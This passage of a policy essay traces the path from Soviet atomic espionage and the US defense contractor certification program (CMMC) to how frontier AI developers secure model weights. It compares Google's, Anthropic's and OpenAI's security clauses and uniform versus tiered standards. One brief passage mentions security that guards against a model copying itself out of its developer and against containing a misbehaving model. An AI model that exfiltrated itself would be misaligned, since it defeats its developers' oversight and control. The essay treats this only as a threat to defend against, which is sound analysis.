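A single spy might exaggerate, misunderstand or work for the other side. When an anonymous person left a secret document at a Soviet office in New York in 1944, Moscow valued it partly because other sources confirmed its contents. Haynes describes the later group of spies at Los Alamos as ideal because Moscow could compare accounts of the same bomb from a senior physicist, a junior physicist and a machinist.

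The sources also filled gaps in one another's knowledge. Fuchs knew more about enriching uranium than about making plutonium, while Nunn May and Broda knew about reactors. In March 1945, Soviet intelligence's New York station listed five people working for it on atomic espionage and said that they still couldn't provide everything the Soviet Union needed.

But extra sources were not always worth the trouble. Harry Gold, the KGB's courier, collected papers from both Fuchs and Greenglass on one trip and suggested seeing both again on the next. His Soviet superior told him that another visit to Greenglass wasn't worthwhile.

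The first trip was a serious mistake for the KGB. American codebreakers later decoded Soviet cables that led the FBI to Fuchs, and the FBI alerted the British. Fuchs helped the FBI identify Gold, who led it to Greenglass and then to the Rosenbergs. Using several sources had made the stolen information more reliable, but because they shared a courier, the loss of one source could expose others.

### The end of sharing

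In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with documents that exposed Nunn May. The news became public in February 1946, while Congress was debating how to control atomic energy after the war. The original bill allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. As Brown recounts, its section on "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information", and the final Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 allowed the death penalty for disclosing restricted data.

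The spy scandal strengthened the case for secrecy, but many Americans already wanted to keep a military monopoly. In the American view, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 replaced the wartime agreements with Britain. In January 1947, Britain secretly decided to build its own bomb.

The new law didn't fix the weakness that had let Fuchs in. When he visited the United States again in November 1947, the Atomic Energy Commission cleared him at Britain's request. The FBI found no record that the commission had asked it to check his name. In February 1950, days after his arrest, the commission said its policy was still to accept British and Canadian clearances, as those countries accepted American ones.

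By the time Fuchs was exposed, the United States and Britain had restored some technical exchange, and Britain was pressing for full collaboration. His exposure ended the slim chance of a joint weapons program. Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, later wrote that the talks went into a "deep freezer" for the rest of his time in office. History of Government's *What's the Context?* (2020), written by British government historians, argues that the case suspended talks but didn't change the fundamentals of atomic cooperation. Intelligence cooperation survived, but the countries had no lasting agreement on nuclear sharing until 1958.

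To reassure the Americans, Britain introduced "positive vetting", a more intrusive check on people in atomic work. Differences between the two countries' laws still caused trouble, and Britain wouldn't let the FBI question Fuchs until weeks after his trial. The FBI complained that the delay had seriously hurt its search for his American contacts. Its agents interviewed him in May.

### One secret under different rules

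The partners shared clearances but not the evidence behind them, so the Americans couldn't judge MI5's doubts about Fuchs for themselves. In March 1950, the FBI proposed that a foreign government submit a written report on anyone it cleared, and that the person fill in a questionnaire the FBI could see. This would have helped more than requiring both countries to use the same standard, because a British official could have applied the standard and still decided that the project needed Fuchs.

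Sharing warnings carried risks too. The documents that exposed Nunn May went to Kim Philby, who led work against Soviet espionage at Britain's foreign intelligence service. Philby was a Soviet spy, and he passed the documents' contents to Moscow.

The Americans could have avoided some of these leaks by refusing to work with Britain. But according to the Joint Committee, nearly all the American scientists with relevant knowledge believed they couldn't have finished the bomb in time without their British and Canadian colleagues. Refusing also wouldn't have prevented the leaks from Hall, Greenglass and Koval.

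Broda's case suggests a narrower remedy. Keeping him out of North America did little to protect the American reports arriving at his laboratory. The Americans would have needed a say in who could use the library in Cambridge.

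## Subcontractor breaches and certification in US defense contracting

The Americans never controlled who could read their reports in Cambridge, and modern weapons programs share secrets much more widely. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, puts the number of companies supplying the US Defense Department at about 200,000, roughly three-quarters of them small businesses. The Pentagon has spent almost a decade trying to make these companies meet minimum security standards, so its experience is useful evidence of how much such standards can do against state hackers.

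### How designs reach small firms

A prime contractor, such as Lockheed Martin for the F-35 fighter, divides a weapon into large assemblies and hires other companies to build many of them. Those companies hire smaller ones to make single parts or to do jobs such as coating and testing. A machine shop needs a drawing of a part to make it, and may also need to know its material and the load it must carry. Copies of one design can therefore end up on the computers of the prime contractor, a subcontractor and several smaller firms.

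Much of this material is "controlled unclassified information", or CUI. The government restricts who may see it, but companies can keep it on their own business networks. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* points out that even a small supplier may hold critical data or be connected to a larger company's network.

### Three thefts

In April 2009, the Wall Street Journal reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data about the F-35's design and electronics, apparently through two or three of the contractors building it. Former officials told the newspaper that the attack seemed to come from China. The program kept its most sensitive data, including details of the flight controls, on computers with no internet connection, and the intruders don't seem to have reached it.

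The second theft was from an Australian aerospace firm with about 50 employees, one of whom looked after all its computers. An intruder got in around July 2016 and stayed until the government learned of the breach in November. An official from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, described the case at a conference in October 2017. The firm was four levels down the chain of contracts and had left default passwords such as "admin" and "guest" on systems reachable from the internet. The intruder took about 30 gigabytes, including data on the F-35, the P-8 patrol aircraft and Australian warships. Australia didn't publicly identify the intruder.

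In June 2018, the Washington Post reported that Chinese government hackers had stolen 614 gigabytes that January and February from a contractor working for the US Navy's undersea warfare center in Rhode Island. The files included material on a secret project called Sea Dragon, sensor data, and the Navy's library of information on electronic warfare for submarines. The contractor kept all of it on an unclassified network, although officials told the newspaper that the material could be considered classified when combined.

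The three cases show that a small or careless supplier can lose secrets that its customers guard well, but not that the hackers had tried the better-protected companies first. The intruder in the Australian case may have been looking for F-35 data, or may have come across a badly protected company and taken whatever it had.

### Firms that vouched for themselves

By the time of the Navy theft, a standard clause in defense contracts already required any company holding CUI to meet 110 security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), such as controlling who has access to files and asking for a second proof of identity at login. The deadline was the end of 2017. A company accepted the clause by signing its contract, and the government seldom checked whether it complied.

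When auditors checked, they found that many companies did not meet the requirements. GAO cites a 2019 report by the Pentagon's inspector general, which found that contractors weren't consistently meeting them. In 2022 the inspector general examined ten research contractors, and according to CSIS all ten were in violation.

Dishonesty is only part of the explanation. The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits the program's outside assessors, had to meet the same standard and began by assessing itself. It admits that its self-assessment was less rigorous than the practice assessment it then paid for and the government's inspection. It blames a conflict of interest, because security staff who report a gap to their bosses may be reporting their own failure.

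From late 2020, the Pentagon required many contractors to rate their own security on a scale from −203 to 110 and submit the score. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company, gave itself 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant told the company that its real score was −142. The company didn't correct the score until June 2023, three months after receiving a government subpoena, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case.

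The government brought that case under the False Claims Act, which lets it recover up to three times its losses from a company that obtained federal money through false statements. Other settlements over defense cybersecurity include $9 million from the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne in 2022, $1.25 million from Penn State University in 2024, and $8.4 million from Raytheon and the company that bought its cybersecurity business in 2025. Insiders reported all four cases, so companies have reason to worry even when government inspections are rare.

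But the Act punishes false statements about security, not weak security itself, so a company that honestly reports a very low score may lose contracts but isn't punished under the Act. A handful of settlements also can't show how many other suppliers report truthfully.

### Certification

The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which added few new security requirements. Its main purpose was to make companies prove they met the existing ones before they could win a contract.

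The first version, issued in January 2020, had five levels and required every company to pass an outside assessment, even for basic security. Small firms complained about the cost and complexity. In November 2021 the Pentagon reduced the five levels to three and let companies with less sensitive information assess themselves. GAO describes the three levels as follows:

| Level | Information the company handles | Requirements | Who checks |
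|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | The company or, for defense-related CUI, an outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | CUI that is critical | The same 110 plus 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

At Levels 2 and 3, the company must also confirm each year that it still complies. CMMC sets requirements according to the sensitivity of the data, and every company at a given level must meet the same minimum. A ten-person workshop and a giant manufacturer must meet the same 110 requirements if they hold the same kind of file. This makes sense for security, because a stolen drawing does as much damage whichever company loses it.

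The minimum security required for CUI is still fairly low compared with the attackers' abilities. Level 3 adds 24 requirements from a list NIST wrote to counter advanced, persistent hackers, such as those working for governments. Most CUI needs only Level 2, even though state hackers stole unclassified files in the Navy case. A company could pass a Level 2 assessment and still be unable to keep out a leading intelligence service.

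The Pentagon completed the rule establishing the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program in October 2024 and the rule putting it into contracts in September 2025. Phase 1 began on November 10, 2025, and relied on self-assessment. Phase 2, a year later, would have required many companies with controlled unclassified information to pass an outside assessment. Level 3 assessments were to follow in November 2027, and CMMC would have applied to all covered contracts from November 2028.

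### The second phase

Phase 2 didn't begin on time because the Pentagon suspended it on July 13, 2026, and gave a task force 60 days to review the whole program. DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2* reports that officials did not rule out canceling CMMC altogether. The Phase 1 self-assessments and the 110 requirements stayed in force, and the government kept the right to inspect selected companies itself.

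In September, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said the department had received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). More than half supported the pause. By late October, the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to deal with the program's problems (Federal News Network, 2026, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*). At the start of December 2026, the United States was therefore again relying mostly on companies' own assurances, although these were backed by more paperwork than in 2017.

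Officials gave a shortage of assessors as one reason for the suspension. Davies said that more than 100,000 companies needed outside assessments and that there were only about 100 approved assessors. Those 100 are organizations, however, and each can employ several people. In December 2025 there were 92 such organizations, with 633 certified assessors. By August 2026 the Cyber AB counted more than 110 organizations and 1,100 assessors.

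Even so, there were too few assessors. A certificate lasts three years, so 100,000 companies would need about 33,000 assessments a year. If each assessment took two people, every assessor would have to work on about 60 a year, or more than one a week. The Cyber AB says about 2,000 contractors had earned Level 2 certificates since early 2025, or only about 1,300 a year.

The 100,000 figure may be too high, though. The Pentagon had expected most small businesses to need only Level 1, which never requires an outside assessment. CSIS explains that prime contractors and some government offices had begun demanding Level 2 from small firms whose work didn't involve CUI, in case they needed to share CUI with them later. Part of the shortage therefore came from demands for certificates that the rules didn't require. The phases would also have spread the assessments over several years, and The Cyber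 AB expected to have enough assessors by the end of 2028.

### What certification costs

Estimates of the cost differ widely because they include different things.

| Estimate for a small company at Level 2 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pentagon: outside assessment, including preparation and staff time | About $102,000 |
| Part of that sum paid to the assessors | About $31,000 |
| Small Business Administration: total cost with an outside assessment | Up to $593,800 |
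| Small Business Administration: total cost with a self-assessment | Up to $388,600 |

The Pentagon's estimate left out the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, because companies with CUI should have been meeting them since 2017. By the Small Business Administration's figures (SBA, 2026), replacing the outside assessment with a self-assessment saves about $205,000, or roughly a third of the total cost of compliance. A company that has never met the requirements would still have to pay most of the rest, unless it chose not to comply.

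The higher figures are also unlikely to be typical. Davies said the SBA's own data suggested that the later phases could cost small and medium-sized businesses more than $7 billion a year. Spread over 100,000 companies, that is about $70,000 each a year, which is still a lot for a machine shop that does only a little defense work.

The theory of weakest-link goods suggests that subsidies could help, and some programs already exist. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon offer grants that can pay for CMMC compliance, and CSIS proposes ten-year federal loans. The Pentagon also pairs experienced contractors with newer ones, which is much like a strong company lending engineers to a weak one, but GAO counted only 65 such pairs in July 2025. The NSA's free security services for defense contractors had about 1,600 participants, less than one percent of the supplier base.

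### Fewer thefts or only more certificates?

CMMC's supporters point mainly to evidence of compliance. The Cyber AB, which has an obvious interest in the program's survival, cites the about 2,000 companies that have passed as evidence that it is working. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, Arrington (2026), a former Pentagon chief information officer, also argues against loosening the standard. Certificates are better evidence of compliance than self-assessments, since an outside assessor interviews employees and tests some of the controls. But the number of certificates doesn't measure how many thefts they prevented.

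It is probably too early to measure any effect of certification on theft. The two thousand certified companies are about one percent of the supplier base, and they volunteered before the deadline, so they may have had better security to begin with. If so, comparing them with uncertified suppliers would make certification look more effective than it is. Counting reported breaches could make it look less effective, because the standard requires better monitoring, and companies that monitor better report more intrusions.

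The delay could let researchers fairly compare companies that passed just before the suspension with similar companies that had booked an assessment and then canceled it. They would need the government's incident reports and would also have to look for stolen files outside the companies' networks.

Davies doubts that certificates are a good measure of security. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she said in September, arguing that an assessment checks a company at one moment while its network and attackers keep changing. She also complained that CMMC ignored the machines on factory floors. The first complaint is fair, but it is a poor reason to return to self-assessment, which has the same weakness and no independent check.

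Companies' confidence isn't a good measure either. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two industry surveys in which contractors had become more confident about compliance while their ability to prove it lagged.

### Did small firms leave?

The Pentagon said in July that CMMC was forcing innovative companies out of defense work. The SBA said the pressure had caused many firms to "leave or consider leaving", but did not say how many had done either. Suppliers told Reuters that high costs and long waits for assessors were making them reconsider defense work (Stone 2026, *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*). GAO, which had no stake in the dispute, described departures as a possibility.

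A fall in the number of suppliers wouldn't by itself show that CMMC was driving firms away, because the number of small businesses winning defense contracts had already dropped by about 43 percent between 2011 and 2020, before CMMC applied to anybody. CMMC may also discourage firms that never appear in supplier counts, since a new company has to pay for security and an assessment before it can bid for its first contract.

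Some departures might even improve security. If a company with default passwords gives up defense work and deletes its drawings, a spy has one fewer place to find them. The Pentagon has to decide whether that is worth having fewer suppliers, slower production and perhaps higher prices. It probably isn't worth it when only one small company can make a part.

Many companies seem to have continued their certification efforts despite the pause. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports on a survey by the security firm Redspin, which found that most respondents already had a Level 2 certificate or were still working toward one, and that spending had hardly changed. Redspin sells CMMC assessments, so its respondents may be keener on certification than most contractors.

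### Did attackers move to other suppliers?

If certification made some suppliers hard to steal from, a state attacker would look for the same files elsewhere, most likely at companies that need only Level 1 but have received more sensitive material. Harper reports that contractors complained about the government's inconsistent marking of CUI. A drawing without the right label could easily end up at a firm that isn't expected to protect it.

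With so few companies certified, this kind of displacement would be very hard to detect. For most spies, the easiest supplier to breach in 2026 was probably one that had already been easy in 2024, so they had little need to change targets. Breaches at uncertified firms would not be enough to show displacement, because the great majority of firms are uncertified. Showing it would require evidence that attacks on uncertified firms rose after other holders of the same designs improved their security.

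CMMC makes it somewhat easier for attackers to choose targets. Contract notices state which level the winner must meet, and certified companies have good reason to advertise their certification. A certificate doesn't show how a company compares with others that passed, but the detailed results go into a Pentagon database that a state could try to steal.

### Lessons about minimum floors

The 2017 clause shows that a minimum security standard can be in force for years while many companies fail to meet it. If a government can't check compliance, the companies that spend least on security have an advantage in bidding because their costs are lower, and the rule can then penalize the companies that obey it.

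CMMC's troubles also fit the theory that the least motivated member limits what a group will accept. The firms with the least money and the smallest defense business found the standard hardest to meet, and their complaints led the Pentagon to suspend outside assessments for everyone. Companies that had paid for certificates lost much of the competitive advantage they expected. If the Pentagon sets another deadline, some firms may reasonably wait to see whether the Pentagon will enforce it.

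There are far fewer frontier AI developers than defense contractors, so a single government team could inspect all of them each year, whereas CMMC needed a new industry of assessors. An assessment costing $100,000 or even several million dollars also wouldn't drive a frontier developer out of business. Finding qualified inspectors would be harder, because the ability to judge defenses against a leading state is much rarer than the ability to check 110 standard requirements.

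The Pentagon could impose CMMC on contractors because it was their customer. It could do the same to AI developers that sell to it, but a developer that doesn't want defense contracts could refuse.

### Parts of one design and whole products

Unlike an AI developer, a defense subcontractor holds only part of what an attacker wants. A company that makes landing gear has no plans for the radar, so a state that wants to understand the whole aircraft has to steal from several suppliers. Better security at one supplier keeps some of the design secret even if the others remain weak.

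For any single drawing, however, protection is close to a weakest-link good. If Lockheed, its subcontractor and a machine shop all have copies, the state needs to steal from only one of them. The shop's security then matters as much as Lockheed's, and extra spending by Lockheed does not protect the shop's copy.

The danger in defense contracting comes from many companies holding the same secret, whereas in AI it comes from a few companies each holding a different, complete and about equally useful product.

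This also changes the strong companies' incentives. A prime contractor can lose its own designs through a careless supplier, and it can refuse to hire suppliers without a certificate. Some primes demanded Level 2 even where the rules didn't. Anthropic can't make OpenAI pass an assessment, and it may even benefit if attackers find OpenAI an easier target. CMMC is therefore a better guide to how a developer should treat its own suppliers, such as cloud companies and data-labeling firms, than to how rival developers would behave under a common standard.

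## What developers' own documents say about rivals' security

Frontier developers mostly set their own security goals, in policies they write and can change. Google and Anthropic both make a version of the weakest-link argument in these policies. Each treats the highest level of security it recommends as one the whole industry should adopt, and neither promises to reach that level alone.

### Google's framework

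Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, lists abilities that would make a model dangerous and recommends a security level for each. Google follows RAND's scale but adds a level, SL2+, with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

| What the model can do | Recommended level | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with modest resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2+ | The people it would help most probably couldn't steal it |
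| Help with severe cyberattacks | SL2+ | States might want it, but defenders can adapt |
| Manipulate people on a large scale | SL2+ | The harm comes more slowly, and society can defend itself |
| Greatly speed up AI progress | SL3 | A thief could build stronger models, but would need more than the weights |
| Do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost | SL4, for the whole field | A thief with enough chips could soon have far more powerful models |

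Only SL4 is meant to stop most operations by leading states. Google's reasoning about weapons also omits the case where a state steals the model and passes it to people who could not have stolen it themselves.

Google says its recommendations will be effective only if the entire field applies them, and will be "of limited social utility if not". This treats security as almost a strict weakest-link good, which is too pessimistic if a state attacks several developers at once or if Google's model is better than the others.

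The framework gives Google two ways to accept less security than it recommends. Google can decide that its existing security is adequate because it matches or exceeds what other developers apply to similar models. It can also lower a recommendation when publicly available models are about as capable and have weaker security.

If anyone can download an equally capable model, securing Google's model does little to protect the public. But if the other model is on a rival's servers, a state still has to steal it, and might fail or get caught. A rival's mediocre security is therefore a much weaker reason for Google to accept mediocre security than a downloadable model would be. The phrase "publicly available" could describe either a model that people can download or one that they can only pay to use.

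Google warned in version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It has since dropped that warning from the overview and raised its recommendation for weapons and cyberattacks from SL2 to SL2+. But it also changed its example of when it might lower a recommendation. The 2025 example was a model no more capable than widely available ones that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. In 2026, Google replaced the condition about harm with a condition that the other models have weaker security.

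### Anthropic's policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve safety and others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The concern here is that a careful company would fall behind, which could happen even if nobody ever stole a model, so it is separate from the argument about theft.

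Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry include security close to SL4. It thinks every frontier developer would probably need this for a model that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, or one that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff. For the first kind of model, Anthropic itself promises only protections at least as strong as its current ones. For the second, it promises a system in which AI searches the logs of all its critical development work for threats, and ambitious research projects on stopping the world's best-resourced attackers, though it doesn't promise that the research will succeed.

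An appendix describes what Anthropic will do in three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that reach Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay if necessary while the lead lasts |
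| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can show that it has contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does |
| One competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table leaves out what may be the most likely case, in which several developers have such models and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in that case, but it hasn't promised to. One careless competitor is therefore enough to release Anthropic from its promise to keep up with the careful ones.

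If Anthropic goes ahead in a dangerous situation on the grounds that its own models add little to the risk, it must explain the decision, including how its protections compare with its competitors' and what it did to encourage regulation. It must also get approval from both its board and the trust that helps oversee the company.

The security that Anthropic's policy recommends for automated research would aim to protect model weights from the strongest attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. Developers and states within such a regime wouldn't have to treat one another as threats to their weights.

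Suppose the United States and China agreed to strict rules and inspections for powerful models. A Chinese company that stole Claude would have to run it under the same safeguards as its own models, so the theft would do less harm to the public. Every member could then design its security to stop only weaker attackers, which would cost much less. But a government can sign an agreement and keep spying, and inspectors might not find a stolen model on a secret computer. Members could also lose secrets to outsiders, as the United States did to Soviet spies whom Britain had cleared.

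### OpenAI, Meta and xAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google's clause about matching other models has no such conditions.

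Meta's February 2025 framework defined danger partly by comparison with existing technology: a model had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model that gave people the same help as a rival's might therefore not count as dangerous. For its most dangerous models, Meta promised protection against theft only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI said in August 2025 that its security could stop a motivated thief who didn't work for a state.

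### How secure the developers are now

The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported on December 4, 2026, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. According to Faisal, Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems, and Reuters couldn't verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that neither fully meets SL3.

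Anthropic's objection is less important than it sounds, given its own documents. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders as well as crime syndicates. In May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the list of attackers its security standard had to stop. It reasoned that the main dangers from its models at the time didn't depend on theft.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic again treated sophisticated insiders as "out of scope", along with state hackers who combine several previously unknown software flaws. Faisal reports that Anthropic said its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, and that no frontier developer met the necessary standard. Anthropic, which could see its own systems, concluded that it couldn't reliably stop a leading state.

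Outsiders have also broken into parts of both companies. According to Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, the security startup Hacktron took over two OpenAI employees' accounts in July, reached the company's internal code, and proposed a harmless change as proof. In October, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #192* that security testers had got into Anthropic's Slack, which its staff use for messages, through flaws in other companies' software. Neither break-in shows that the testers could have taken model weights. But a startup has far fewer resources than a state, and messages and code are useful to a spy looking for research methods or planning a larger theft.

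The security blog ai.rud.is (2026) notes that Anthropic's after-the-fact checks on how its staff use AI don't yet cover every employee or all activity on sensitive computers. It also points out that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic sold to the public, has the same weights as the invitation-only Mythos 5, but with different filters around them. Restricting access to Mythos 5 therefore did nothing to protect its weights from theft, because anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would have the same model.

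Less is known about the other developers. Google says its actual security may commonly exceed the levels it recommends. It also has long experience with security, having publicly reported a break-in from China in January 2010, and this may give it an advantage over younger companies. However, there is no public rating of how well it protects its model weights.

### Is anyone clearly the weakest?

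| Developer | Stated security goal or limit | Reported level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safeguards that depend on a model's abilities | At or just below SL3 |
| Anthropic | Excludes sophisticated insiders and the most advanced state attacks | At or just below SL3, which Anthropic disputes |
| Google | SL2+ to SL4, depending on the model's abilities | No public rating |
| Meta | For its most dangerous models, whatever is feasible and practicable | No public rating |
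| xAI | Stop motivated thieves who don't work for a state | No public rating |

For most models, the developers' stated security goals that are specific enough to compare fall near the line between stopping criminals and stopping states. No company stands out as the weakest link against a leading state, because none has shown that it could keep one out. The differences between companies probably matter more to a smaller state, a criminal group or a dishonest employee.

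The companies also can't be ranked fairly from the public record, because some disclose more than others. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic with revealing alarming information that it didn't have to disclose. A company that admits its monitoring has gaps may look weaker than one with larger gaps that publishes nothing.

Several companies share some weaknesses. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI also relies heavily on Slack. A state that found a way into Slack could read messages at both companies, so neither would be the weaker link for that attack.

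For attacks by leading states, the weakest-link argument is therefore more a prediction of what would happen if one developer reached SL4 while the others stayed at SL3 than a description of the industry in 2026.

### Could matching rivals keep everyone at a low level?

Suppose developers A, B and C each have a model that calls for SL4, but all three are at SL3. If they all had Google's clause, each could point to the other two and call its own security adequate, so none would have to improve to comply with its policy. They would satisfy the clause equally well if all three were at SL4, so it doesn't favor the higher level. The weakest-link game has the same problem.

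If Google had a model that could automate a research team, it could cite the Financial Times report as evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic protected similar models at SL3, and decide that it didn't need SL4. The clause would allow this, though there is no sign that Google has done it.

OpenAI's condition that it must stay ahead of the careless rival, C, is better, but it still sets a weak minimum because that minimum depends on C's security. If C is at SL2, OpenAI could reduce its safeguards to slightly above SL2 as long as it met its other conditions. If C then improved, OpenAI would have to improve too or give up the exception.

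Anthropic's promise to copy better protections works in the other direction, because Anthropic would have to make a serious effort to follow if B found a cheap way to reach SL4. But the promise depends on cost. Google owns many of its data centers and designs its own chips, so it might be able to protect its weights in ways that would cost Anthropic far more, and Anthropic could then decline to follow without breaking its promise.

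Anthropic's promise to match a group of careful competitors is also weak because it applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them have already contained the risk. If every developer adopted this rule, they could all wait for one another to start. Developers could avoid this by each promising to reach SL4 by a certain date if the others made the same promise, provided that someone could check whether they kept it.

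Google's clause doesn't specify whether the company should compare its security with that of the best-protected similar model, the average one or the worst. Google could fix much of the problem by changing a few words to specify the best-protected one, which would push it to improve its own security. It could also announce when it relied on the clause and let an outside auditor check the comparison, since Google can't see most of what its rivals do to protect their weights.

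These clauses are more likely to slow security improvements than to weaken security. They let a company do less but don't require it to, and every developer still has an expensive model to protect. But the loss a company itself would face may justify only SL3, and the recommended levels were supposed to push it further. If a clause excuses a company because its rivals have also stopped at SL3, it removes that pressure just when the public needs it.

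### The case for going first

Unilateral hardening most clearly benefits a company with a large lead, since a thief can't get an equivalent model from a rival. Harjas argues that staying ahead of China, which American developers use to justify moving fast, is worth little if China can steal the model. The theft of a model that could do AI research would also leave the developer no time to slow down and work on safety.

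Anthropic promises to delay a dangerous model while it is in the lead, but only as long as it thinks that lead is significant. If a competitor stole the model, Anthropic could lose its lead and, with it, its strongest commitment to caution. It therefore needs good security to keep the promise, and can't leave that security to the rest of the industry.

Some threats also can't move to a rival. Google notes that security protects against people who secretly alter a model, and against a model that copies itself out of the company. A saboteur who wants to corrupt the model that a particular government uses has to attack that model's developer. If OpenAI's security contains a misbehaving model, that model doesn't become a danger at Anthropic instead. Developers should pay for protection against these threats even if the weakest-link argument is correct about foreign spies.

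A company at SL3 can also stop attackers who would never get into a better-protected rival. Criminals, dishonest employees and smaller states far outnumber leading intelligence services, and some of them will give up after failing instead of trying another developer.

The first company to reach SL4 could also make SL4 cheaper for the others. It would learn which measures work, persuade suppliers to build equipment that doesn't yet exist, and find out how much the precautions slow its researchers. If the company is willing to share a good design, rivals could copy it without paying for the failed ones. Anthropic's planned security research could lower rivals' costs in this way even if Anthropic never reaches SL4.

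A working example would also make it easier for a government to require SL4. Companies can tell a regulator that a standard is impossible to meet, and the regulator may not know enough to disagree. That claim is much harder to make once a competitor has met the standard and is still releasing good models. The company that paid for the improvement would also have a reason to support a rule requiring its rivals to do the same.

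### The case for waiting

The main drawback of strong security is that it slows people down. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports Rosen's view that the companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. Researchers would wait longer for approvals and find it harder to share code or try new tools. Google recommends lower security levels for most dangerous abilities partly because stronger security would hinder innovation.

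The delay could even make theft more harmful. Suppose A is two months ahead of C, and stricter security slows A's progress by 10 percent. C catches up after 20 months, or after eight if the slowdown is 25 percent. From then on, the best model belongs to a company that skipped the precautions, and a state can steal it more easily than it could have stolen A's.

This is the strongest reason for Anthropic not to promise SL4 alone. But waiting is also risky in the same example, because a theft from A would give the thief the entire two-month lead at once. Whether A should accept the delay depends on how likely a theft is and how much the precautions slow A's work, and no developer has published good figures on either.

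If several developers have equally useful models, the first to strengthen its security would bear the full cost of doing so, but much of the public benefit would come only once its rivals did the same.

These objections apply much better to SL4 than to the SL3 work the companies haven't finished. Preventing outsiders from taking over employee accounts, for example, shouldn't require cutting researchers off from the internet or giving up a lead. A company also doesn't need its rivals' cooperation to extend monitoring to all its sensitive computers. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between how the companies describe the risks and how much they spend on security. She told the Financial Times that they could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to".

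Rosen wants the government to give the companies classified threat assessments and specialist help. That would make moving first less of a burden, because a developer that knows how a particular state operates can concentrate on the precautions that would stop that state and spare its researchers some of the others.

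## Uniform minimum standards and requirements that rise with risk

The developers' own policies let each company do less when its rivals do less, so governments might set the level of security themselves. They could impose a single minimum standard that every covered developer must meet, or a tiered requirement that rises with the danger or capability of the model a developer holds.

A uniform minimum might require every company that trains models above a certain size to reach SL3. A tiered rule might require SL2 from most of them, SL3 from those whose models could help make a biological weapon, and SL4 from any company whose model could do AI research by itself. The tiered rule costs less for companies with less capable models and requires more security where a theft would do the most harm.

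A rule can also combine a uniform minimum with requirements that rise with risk. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample framework for developers that requires at least SL3, and more for riskier models. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is closer to a uniform minimum alone. It is voluntary, and the government intended it to contribute to a global standard with baseline requirements.

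### A floor and a tier compared

Suppose a state has a 0.6 chance of stealing the model of each of three developers. Rule one lowers the chance to 0.3 at all three. Rule two lowers it to 0.05 at the leading developer and leaves it at 0.6 at the other two.

If the models are equally useful and the state attacks once, it succeeds with probability 0.3 under rule one and 0.6 under rule two. The probability was already 0.6 before either rule, so rule two gives the public no benefit in this case.

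The answer changes if the leader's model is worth more than the others. Let each of the other models be worth 1 to the state and the leader's be worth V. Under rule one, the state attacks the leader, with an expected gain of 0.3 × V. Under rule two, it attacks one of the others, with an expected gain of 0.6, unless V is above 12, in which case it attacks the leader. Rule two therefore gives the state a smaller expected gain when 0.3 × V is more than 0.6, or when the leader's model is worth more than twice as much as each of the others. The table shows the state's expected gain from its best single attack under each rule, and under a combined rule that limits an attack's chance of success to 0.05 against the leader and 0.3 against the others.

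| Value of the leader's model | Rule one (floor) | Rule two (leader only) | Both |
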